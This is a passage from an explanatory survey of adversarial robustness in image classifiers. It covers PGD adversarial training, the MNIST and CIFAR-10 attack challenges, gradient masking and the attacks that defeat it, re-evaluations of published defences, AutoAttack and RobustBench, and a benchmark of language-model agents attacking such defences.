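Widening the PGD-trained network cut its training loss by a factor of about 50, to 0.0218. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct label, so the wide network had learned to label its training photographs almost perfectly even under attack. Yet its accuracy on attacked test photographs was only 2.1 points higher than the narrow network's, while its clean accuracy was 7.9 points higher. This suggests that the wide network was already large enough to fit the attacks used in training, but that its robustness did not carry over well to new photographs. Mądry and colleagues expected still larger networks to improve the result, but this comparison gives little reason to think that size alone would be enough.

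Even the 2.1-point difference may be partly due to chance, because the comparison uses only one network of each width, and two networks trained by the same recipe can differ by a similar amount. A second wide network, which the group trained the same way for MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* (2017), scored 47.04% under 20-step PGD, 1.2 points more than the one in the paper.

### Budgets and norms outside the training

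Mądry and colleagues also tested the networks at budgets not used in training, with 100-step attacks that could reach the edge of the budget from any starting point. Both networks did as well or better at budgets smaller than the training budget. At larger budgets, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined smoothly, while the MNIST network's dropped sharply just past 0.3. Mądry and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from the MNIST network's first layer, whose filters ignore pixel values below a cut-off and may be tuned to the exact training budget. The MNIST result therefore holds only against an attacker who stays within the training budget or barely exceeds it.

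Mądry and colleagues at first overestimated the network's robustness to L2 perturbations. PGD failed to find adversarial examples for most digits even at an L2 budget of 4.5, and they interpreted this as significant resistance in an early version of the paper. Changes of that size can make people misread a digit, so high accuracy at that budget should have been a warning. In a later revision, they added an attack that uses only the network's predicted label, without gradients. It showed that the network was far more fragile than PGD had suggested, although still more robust than an ordinary network. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports the same failure of gradient-based attacks in the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes.

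### Two public challenges

In June and July 2017 the group invited anyone to attack two networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. They published the design and training code but kept the weights secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, changing each pixel by no more than the limit used in training.

While the network's weights were secret, the strongest attack in MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017) reduced its accuracy to 92.76%. That attack was AdvGAN, which trains a second network to produce adversarial examples. Florian Tramèr had earlier reduced accuracy to 93.54% by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies. On CIFAR-10, no listed entry beat the organisers' transfer attack, which reduced the network's accuracy to 63.39%.

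The group then published the networks' weights, in October 2017 for MNIST and December 2017 for CIFAR-10, and the challenges continued as white-box contests. The table shows some of the main attacks on these two networks, including some from outside the contests.

| Attack | Year | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best PGD attack | 2017 | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 2018 | 88.79% | 44.71% |
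| Plain PGD, carefully tuned | 2019 | 88.21% | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | 2019 | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| PGD with output-diversified starts | 2020 | 88.13% | 44.00% |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| Guided Local Attack | 2021 | 88.00% | |

The MNIST score fell by 1.62 points, or 162 digits, in almost four years, before the group stopped taking entries in May 2022. The CIFAR-10 score had fallen by 3.04 points by 2020. Other defences often lost far more when someone attacked them properly. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of 13 of 49 models to more than ten points below the published figure.

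Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The contests largely support this, provided that PGD gets enough computation and careful settings. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) tuned the step size, the loss and the rule for using the gradient. Their plain PGD came within 0.21 points of the lowest MNIST score in the table and 0.51 points of the lowest CIFAR-10 score.

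The remaining gap on CIFAR-10 came partly from the loss. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack targets each wrong label in turn, as BETA does. They illustrate the advantage with a classifier that takes a single number and chooses among three labels. Raising the number brings one wrong label closer to winning, but it can't win within the budget. Lowering the number lets the other wrong label win. An attack on the margin moves toward whichever wrong label scores higher at the starting point, so in this example a random start goes the right way half the time, and two starts succeed 75% of the time. Targeting each label separately always succeeds in this example. On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted with one start per wrong label was a stronger attack than ordinary PGD with hundreds of starts.

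The starting points matter too. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found that random starts on a robust CIFAR-10 network look different as images but give nearly the same scores for the labels. They spent two steps pushing the scores in a random direction before starting PGD, which made the starting points' scores about 15 times farther apart. With the same total number of steps, this lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45%. Their best result, 44.00%, took 3,000 steps per image, whereas MultiTargeted had needed about 180,000 to reach 44.03%. This weakens the evidence from the 100,000 random restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran, since those starts may have been less varied than they looked.

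The MNIST network is a harder case for the conjecture. Tuned PGD needed 1,000 steps from each of 1,800 starts to lower its accuracy to 88.21%. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that tries random changes and uses no gradients, lowered it to 88.56% with only 5,000 tries per image, while AutoAttack's gradient-based parts left it at 90.57% or more. On CIFAR-10, the best gradient-based part was stronger, lowering accuracy to 44.28% compared with 53.10% for Square Attack. The MNIST network's gradients are therefore a poor guide to finding successful attacks, even with the kind of change it trained on. Gowal and colleagues similarly found that its loss is not smooth near the test digits and that attacks need many restarts to avoid getting stuck.

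### How much two small datasets can settle

Mądry and colleagues conclude in their introduction that "secure neural networks are within reach", but in the CIFAR-10 section they describe the robustness there as "still far from satisfactory". An earlier version of the paper had the heading "Towards Universally Robust Networks?", and the later revision dropped the question mark. They expected further work to achieve on CIFAR-10 what they had achieved on MNIST, mainly because PGD reliably found damaging changes to the images during training and the loss on the changed images kept falling.

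The results show that a network can keep much of its accuracy after years of public attack by people who know its weights. They fall well short of security on photographs, since an attacker could still fool the CIFAR-10 network on more than half of the test images. RobustBench lists several later networks with more than 65% robust accuracy at the same budget.

Both contests tested only changes within a fixed L∞ limit. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) dropped the limit on each pixel and found adversarial digits with little visible distortion, although some of their pixels had changed by far more than 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues evaded the same kind of network by rotating a digit by 20 degrees before running a multi-step gradient attack. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), by Schott, Rauber and colleagues,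 found that the MNIST network was also highly vulnerable to attacks that change only a few pixels, and that it gave confident labels to images people could not recognise.

The results on the two datasets also can't establish how robustness depends on input size. A CIFAR-10 photograph has about four times as many input values as an MNIST digit, and under the strongest attack in the paper, the CIFAR-10 network kept 52% of its clean accuracy, compared with 90% for the MNIST network. But photographs also vary far more than digits, the perturbations allowed on CIFAR-10 are about a tenth as large, and the two networks have different designs. Mądry and colleagues did not run an experiment that varied input size while holding these other factors fixed.

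## Why did most other defences fail?

Most rival defences stopped the attacks their inventors tried but left the adversarial examples in place. The usual reason was gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to guide an attack to these examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence makes it unavoidable. They don't use the term for cases like FGSM training, where the network learns misleading gradients by itself.

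An image has an adversarial example whenever the network mislabels some image within the perturbation budget. The gradient only helps the attacker find that mislabelled image, so an attacker who loses the gradient can look for another way to find it.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step without a useful slope, such as rounding, or numerically unstable arithmetic. Suppose a classifier labels a single pixel "dark" below 0.55 and "light" above, and a defence first rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and so do all the values close to it, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker who can change the pixel by up to 0.04 can still raise it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and changes the label to "light".

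Athalye and colleagues attack such defences with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack uses the real defence to compute the scores, but replaces it with a similar, smooth function to compute the gradient. Rounding hardly changes a pixel, so the attacker can replace it with a function that leaves the pixel unchanged, which has a slope of 1. In the example, the gradient then points upwards and the attack reaches 0.56. The gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

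Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time, such as resizing each image by a random amount. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3 on half of the random draws and −1 on the other half. Raising the pixel increases the loss on average, but an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient from one draw at each step will move the pixel up and down equally often. If the attack averages the gradient over ten draws before each step, it moves the pixel the right way about 95% of the time. This averaging is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). It works against these defences because the randomness makes the right direction harder to estimate but doesn't remove the images that fool the network on most draws.

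Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations, such as a loop that repeatedly cleans up the image before the network sees it. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per step. If each of 100 steps multiplies it by 0.9, less than 0.003% remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. In both cases the gradient no longer guides the attack, but the network's labels are unaffected. An attacker can avoid needing the loop's gradient by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. The attacker can also use BPDA, treating the loop as if it did nothing when computing the gradient.

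### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, which has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
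- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives a recent example of the third sign. A ResNet-20 network kept 16% accuracy under a many-step attack that could change every pixel by the full range from black to white. An attack that strong should have reduced its accuracy to zero. The researchers attributed this to the combination of this network with the cross-entropy loss, and refined APGD instead of trusting the score.

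Researchers can also mistake evidence of gradient masking for evidence against it. One defence from 2019, which combined many networks through an error-correcting code, kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. Its inventors presented the same graph as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to an unnecessary chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients unstable.

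The list doesn't catch every case, because a model can mask its gradients without any obviously suspicious part. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in a model whose components were all differentiable.

### The re-evaluations of 2017 and 2018

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A detector leaves the classifier as it is and rejects inputs that look suspicious, so an attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector. At the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any defence had faced an adaptive attack. A detector that recognises the output of known attacks may have learned only features specific to those attacks, which an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid.

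In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues also tested nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose designers claimed they could withstand a white-box attacker. They left out two defences that came with proofs and one presented as secure only against black-box attacks. They tested each defence only on the dataset and kind of perturbation for which its designers claimed robustness.

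| Defence | What it does | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects unusual distances between an input and its neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | 0% |
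| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 55% |
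| PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Trains on PGD examples | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (Na and colleagues) | Adds examples made on an earlier network | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L∞) | 15% |

The L2 budgets in this table are per-pixel root mean squares, so they are not comparable with the L2 budgets elsewhere. If a defence's inventors also combined it with adversarial training, the table gives the figure for the defence alone.

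Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Defense-GAN's principle also failed, because its generator can itself produce adversarial examples, and a perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged. The actual program searches imperfectly for the nearest image the generator can produce, and often turned these examples into harmless images. The BPDA attack still succeeded on 45% of digits.

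Several of the original tests were too weak for the defences they evaluated. The test of stochastic activation pruning used only one gradient step on one random draw. The paper on random resizing reported 32.8% accuracy and dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced that accuracy to zero. The neighbour-distance method was meant only to recognise adversarial examples, but it failed even at that. It passed 97% of confidently misclassified images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones, even though the misclassified images had not been designed to evade it.

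Both defences that held up were forms of adversarial training, but Na and colleagues had claimed much less robustness than Mądry and colleagues. At half the usual perturbation budget, the network by Na and colleagues kept about 15% accuracy, while the one by Mądry and colleagues kept more than 70%.

### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, one such defence, can undo some of the benefit of adversarial training. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors believed that adversarial examples arise because networks respond to pixels almost linearly, and they designed the encoding to prevent this.

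The encoded values jump between zero and one, so they have no useful slope and ordinary PGD can't work on the encoded image. The inventors therefore devised a new many-step attack for it. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031, a network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy under this attack. Adversarial training with the same attack raised that to 80%, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

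In one of their own tests, a transfer attack using adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced accuracy to 67%. That was 13 points lower than under the white-box attack, which suggested a problem.

Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA, keeping the real encoding to compute the scores but replacing each sudden jump with a ramp to compute the gradient, so that the gradient indicated which way to move a pixel. Without adversarial training, the encoded network had 1% accuracy left at a budget of 0.015 and none at 0.031, no better than an undefended network. For the encoded network with adversarial training, they reproduced the 80% accuracy using the inventors' attack, then lowered it to 30% using their own.

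The network scored 17 points below one trained with plain PGD. As in FGSM training, the attack used in training was too weak, but here it took many steps and was weak because of the encoding.

### Thirteen more defences in 2020

By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included an adaptive attack on it, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and broke them all. They used only well-known tools, whereas the 2018 study had needed new techniques. Researchers from twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

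The table shows seven of the defences, all on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 unless it says otherwise.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Gives each label a code and trains a network for each digit of it | 57% | under 5% |
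| Ensemble diversity (budget 0.01) | Trains several networks to differ in the wrong labels they favour | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains with a different loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Mixup inference | Averages the scores over blends with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes pixels at random and rebuilds the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a separate detector for each label | 55% | 37% |

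Sometimes the earlier attack had stopped too soon. The original evaluation of the diverse ensemble used ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and using 250 lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times brought it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original. A few repeats of this attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

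In other cases the attack pursued the wrong objective. With asymmetrical adversarial training, an attacker has to get past only the detector for the label the classifier chose. The inventors' attack wasted its budget by trying to raise the detector scores for all the wrong labels at once. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to hold, because it was simple and its inventors had tested it well, but they broke it by attacking one label at a time. For mixup inference, the inventors had averaged the results of several failed attacks instead of averaging the gradients within one attack. Under a proper test, the network's accuracy was 43.9%, hardly better than the 42.5% it had without the defence.

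Detectors did no better than in 2017. One checked whether adding noise to an image shifted the classifier's scores unusually, and its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose scores matched those of a real image from another class and also held steady under noise. The detector caught none of them. A detector for speech recordings fared little better. An attacker needed a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels to get past it, compared with 41 for an undefended system.

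Like thermometer encoding, ME-Net weakened adversarial training. Its network reached over 40% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone, but only 32% when ME-Net was added. A component that interferes with PGD also interferes with training that relies on PGD. The k-winners-take-all network lost nearly all its robust accuracy. That defence deliberately breaks up the gradient, but averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of an image restored a usable direction for the attack.

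### Purification and ensembles since then

Purification, a later defence similar to PixelDefend, uses a second model to try to remove whatever an attacker has added to an image before the image is classified. A well-known version, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that turns noise into a picture over many small steps. The process is awkward to attack because it is random and long.

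DiffPure had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but its randomness soon raised concerns about gradient masking, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts. A stronger attack in *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered the figure to 46.88% at 8/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that AutoAttack may not work well on diffusion-based defences and proposed testing them with PGD combined with EOT, which *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) then adopted.

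*ADBM* (2024) still judged the tests of DiffPure insufficient. Its attack computes the full gradient through the whole purification process and averages over many random draws. Adding more steps or draws did not help, which suggests that the attack was close to the limit of this approach. Diffusion purification has therefore kept more accuracy than most of the 2018 defences did, but its 46.88% is well below the 65% or more that several networks on RobustBench reach under AutoAttack.

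A 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines signals from a network's intermediate layers at several noisy image resolutions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining the signals cause severe gradient masking. Standard adaptive attacks cut its accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. An earlier version of the report had a bug that made the perturbations ten times too large. Attackers' mistakes like this are easier to catch than defenders' mistakes, because anyone with the altered images can measure how far they are from the originals.

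### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of these failures came from attacks with badly chosen settings. AutoAttack avoids this by having no settings to choose. It runs four attacks in turn, and an image counts as robust only if it survives them all:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a loss based on the margin, scaled so that multiplying all the network's scores by the same number makes no difference.
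- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
- Square Attack, the one part that needs no gradients.

The scaled loss helps with networks like the one trained with the Max-Mahalanobis loss. That network's top score was typically near 0 and its other scores near −200, and cross-entropy gives a poor gradient when scores are that far apart. Square Attack provides a partial check for gradient masking because it doesn't use gradients.

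RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To keep the ranking meaningful, it admits only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and run no optimisation loop when classifying. These rules exclude the most obvious cases of shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients, as well as randomised defences such as DiffPure. The rules reflect what a fixed test can measure reliably, so an excluded defence isn't necessarily a bad one.

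AutoAttack may be weaker than an attack designed by hand, even on defences that it can run on. It had covered four of the thirteen defences from 2020, and it only partly broke two of those four, both of which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. They explain that no fixed test can be enough, because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

Testing defences at a single budget is another weakness. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the network on each image, so one run gives the accuracy at every budget. They divide a fixed amount of computation among several such attacks, giving more to those that most improve the result. When they varied the budget for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking.

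Scionis and colleagues also compared their ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 models that they had not used to design them. At RobustBench's usual L2 budgets, their largest ensemble lowered accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack on every model, and by 1.5 points more on average. At the usual L∞ budgets, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more. So for L∞, where researchers have worked hardest, two rather different sets of attacks produce almost the same accuracy figures. However, the new ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues say the ensembles don't faithfully test defences that obfuscate gradients.

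Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for weak spots by picking training images close to a decision boundary, giving each one the most plausible wrong label, and training the network as usual. They then check how easily a small change to one of these "canaries" makes the network predict its original label.

Mislabelled images, called canaries, made up 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, and a PGD-trained network learned the wrong label for 67.4% of them. A 20-step attack at 8/255 restored the original label for 91.1% of these learned canaries, while an ordinary attack on correctly classified images succeeded 36.8% of the time. Although a network trained with TRADES had similar robust accuracy, the attack restored the original label for 64.3% of its learned canaries.

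The audit shows that two networks with similar average robustness can behave quite differently on their weakest examples. It doesn't show that the published robust accuracies are too high, because it deliberately creates isolated mistakes near a boundary, and restoring the right label is easier than an attacker's usual task of producing a wrong one. Jung and Szyller also tested two certified defences and found no certificate violations.

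### Can language models do the attacking?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so many published defences may never face a good one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, ICML 2025) tested whether agents built on large language models could do this work. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of exercise-style defences but only 37% of real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke almost as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

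The first preprint, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), reported lower figures. The best agent on real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 21% of them. The researchers had searched over 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code, but most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 working implementations. The 24 exercises came from a course in which the defences are deliberately easy to read. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts accuracy to below half the clean accuracy. By this standard, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with a reported accuracy of 45.8% under attack, would narrowly count as unbroken.

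The agents worked in four stages, and the preprint records how many of the 51 defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through at each:

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Obtain gradients from it | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary software trouble. No model in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. The models also failed at the central task, never finding the right fix when a defence gave gradients that didn't help the attack.

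A success in this benchmark is weaker evidence than a published break, because the researchers may have run some defences with poor settings. The results also cover only models from 2024 and 2025. Much stronger ones have appeared since, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### What does survival show?

Adversarial training has outlasted most of its rivals, and the more varied the attacks it has survived, the stronger the evidence that it is sound. Suppose seven in nine new defences are weak, as in the 2018 study, and a skilled attacker breaks nine in ten weak defences. A defence that survives one attacker then has a 2/(2 + 0.7), or 74%, chance of being sound. Surviving a second, independent attacker raises this to 97%, but it stays at 74% if the second attacker repeats the first one's attack.

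The public attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues give some evidence of its robustness but don't prove it. The network has no component that hides its gradients, and Mądry and colleagues ran all five checks on the list of warning signs. But nearly all the strongest attacks follow gradients. Square Attack, the main check that doesn't use them, is much weaker on this network, so it can't rule out adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, which only a proof could do.

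Calling a defence adversarial training doesn't guarantee that it works either. FGSM training masks gradients, and attackers broke adversarial logit pairing, a variant for ImageNet, within months of its publication. PGD training differs partly in how little Mądry and colleagues claimed for it. They tested their network with a strong attack and reported 45.8% accuracy, whereas the 80% reported for thermometer encoding came from a weaker attack. Na and colleagues also tested with a strong attack, and their much lower figure held up too.

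## Is robustness on MNIST more than a by-product of simple images?

Robustness on MNIST is largely a by-product of simple images. The digits are almost purely black and white, so the network that Mądry and colleagues trained can ignore small changes to dark pixels. This doesn't work on photographs, and on digits it fails against attacks measured in norms other than the one used in training. But the network learned to do this through adversarial training, without being designed to, and it is more robust than one that simply rounds its input.

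### Three filters out of 32

Mądry and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained MNIST network with two adversarially trained ones from their public challenge. In both robust networks only three of the 32 first-layer filters were in use, and each had a single non-zero weight, so it read one pixel at a time instead of a small patch. Together with the ReLU unit that follows it, such a filter computes

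ReLU(αx − β)

where x is the pixel value and α and β are constants. The output stays at zero until x passes a threshold. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), give approximate constants for one of the two networks. Two of its filters have a threshold of 0.3, which is also the training budget, and the third has a threshold of 0.7. The table shows their outputs for a black and a white pixel, before and after the largest permitted change. The last column shows what rounding to the nearer of 0 and 1 would do instead.

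| Pixel value x | ReLU(0.6(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(1.34(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(0.86(x − 0.7)) | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black raised to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White, 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 1 |
| White lowered to 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 | 1 |

The filters block the change to the black pixel. They let the change to the white pixel through, but the first two filters still give a clearly higher output for the dimmed white pixel than for the brightened black one.

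The later layers had also adapted. In the second layer, only the weights connected to the three working filters mattered. In the output layer, the biases (constants added to each label's score) varied widely between labels, and the pattern was similar in both robust networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy to attack, so the network learns to predict them less readily.

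### Rounding instead of training

If thresholds account for most of the robustness, building them into a network should make adversarial training unnecessary. Mądry and colleagues tried manually adding the features they had found, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. In an appendix to their 2017 paper on ensemble training, Tramèr and colleagues report success with a simpler version, which rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to an ordinary network. At a budget of 0.3, a many-step version of FGSM then caused at most 11.4% errors, about as many as the strongest attacks in Mądry and colleagues' paper caused on the adversarially trained network.

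Rounding works because a change of 0.3 can only push a pixel across the midpoint if the pixel starts between 0.2 and 0.8. In an average MNIST digit, about 47 of the 784 pixels (6%) start in that range. The attacker can alter the whole image, but only those pixels can differ in the rounded image the network receives.

The two results probably differ because a ReLU threshold removes less than rounding does. In the table, dimming a white pixel lowers the second filter's output from 0.94 to 0.54, and training only on unaltered digits doesn't prepare a network for such changes. Adversarial training adjusts the later layers to these changes, which rounding would remove. Mądry and colleagues don't describe their hand-built networks in any detail, so this explanation is hard to check.

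Rounding may also have looked better than it was, because it shatters the gradient. Schott and colleagues got around this the way BPDA does, and also ran many other attacks. Under the best attack for each image, a network trained and tested on rounded digits kept 64% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, while the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 88%. One many-step gradient attack alone brought the rounding network down to 70%.

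PGD training therefore raised accuracy by about 24 points more than rounding did at this budget. Schott and colleagues still conclude that it performs "not much better", because the median size of the smallest change that fooled each network was 0.34 for both. The two results are compatible because the adversarially trained network's accuracy drops sharply just past 0.3, and its lead is gone by 0.34.

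The two kinds of network also share a weakness. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits before attacking, both the rounding network and the adversarially trained one fell to 65% accuracy, although rotation alone caused an error rate under 5%. Also flipping five random pixels per image brought both below 50%.

### Fewer pixels, larger changes

A threshold at 0.3 is no obstacle to an attacker who may turn a pixel from black to white. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, removed the cap on each pixel and used an attack called EAD, which looks for the change δ that minimises

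c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here f is low when the altered image fools a network by a chosen margin, and c sets the weight on f. The other two terms keep the L1 and L2 norms of the change to the image small. The L1 term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many.

The adversarial examples were made on three ordinarily trained networks and then tested on the robust one. With a small margin, EAD fooled the robust network on 39.9% of 1,000 digits, with an average L2 change of 2.6. A larger margin raised the success rate to 94.5% and the average change to 4.2. PGD fooled the network almost every time once its budget reached 0.8, but its average L2 change was 13.3.

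The 39.9% figure is more informative, because an L2 change of 4.2 is close to the 4.5 at which, according to Mądry and colleagues, people may also misread the digit. Sharma and Chen judged the distortion from sample images and did not test how other people read them.

Schott and colleagues tested the network more thoroughly in three norms. The third, L0, counts the changed pixels, however large each change is. The table gives accuracy at a fixed budget, with the median size of the smallest successful change in brackets.

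| Network | L∞, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
| Ordinary, rounded input | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| Mądry and colleagues | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |
| Generative (ABS) | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
| Generative, rounded input | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

Adversarial training made the network somewhat more robust than an ordinary one in L2, but less robust in L0, where changing four pixels was typically enough to cause a mistake. The Pointwise Attack, which showed the weakness in L0, adds black and white specks until the network makes a mistake. It then restores the pixels one at a time, as long as the mistake remains.

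ABS ("analysis by synthesis") is the researchers' own alternative. They trained a separate image generator for each of the ten digits. To classify an image, the program searches each generator for the output that best matches it, starting from the best of 8,000 random guesses and improving it over 50 gradient steps. It then picks the digit whose generator scores best. The score depends on the squared distance between the image and its reconstruction, so a small L2 change can shift it only by a limited amount. To people, many of the smallest changes that fooled ABS looked like a blend of two digits, while those that fooled the network of Mądry and colleagues made little sense.

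Neither version of ABS does well in all three norms, and both may be less robust than they look because the search hides the gradient from an attacker. Schott and colleagues acknowledge this, though they did design an attack specifically for ABS. The approach also didn't carry over easily to photographs. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 labelled only 54% of unaltered images correctly.

### Training against several norms at once

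Adversarial training can include attacks in several norms, but increasing robustness in one norm can reduce it in another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an invented task. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that are each very slightly correlated with it. An L∞ attacker can shift all the weak features towards the wrong label with a tiny change to each, while an L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature by using the whole perturbation budget on it.

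The L∞ attack on an input labelled +1 and the L1 attack on an input labelled −1 produce inputs that look exactly the same, with a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. No classifier can get both right, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks average at most 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

Real images may not behave this way, so Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on MNIST. They combined attacks in two ways, training either on the examples from every attack or only on the most damaging example for each image. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test digits under the best of several attacks in each norm. In the last column, the attacker can choose the norm separately for each digit.

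| Training attack | L∞, 0.3 | L2, 2 | L1, 10 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| All three, every example | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
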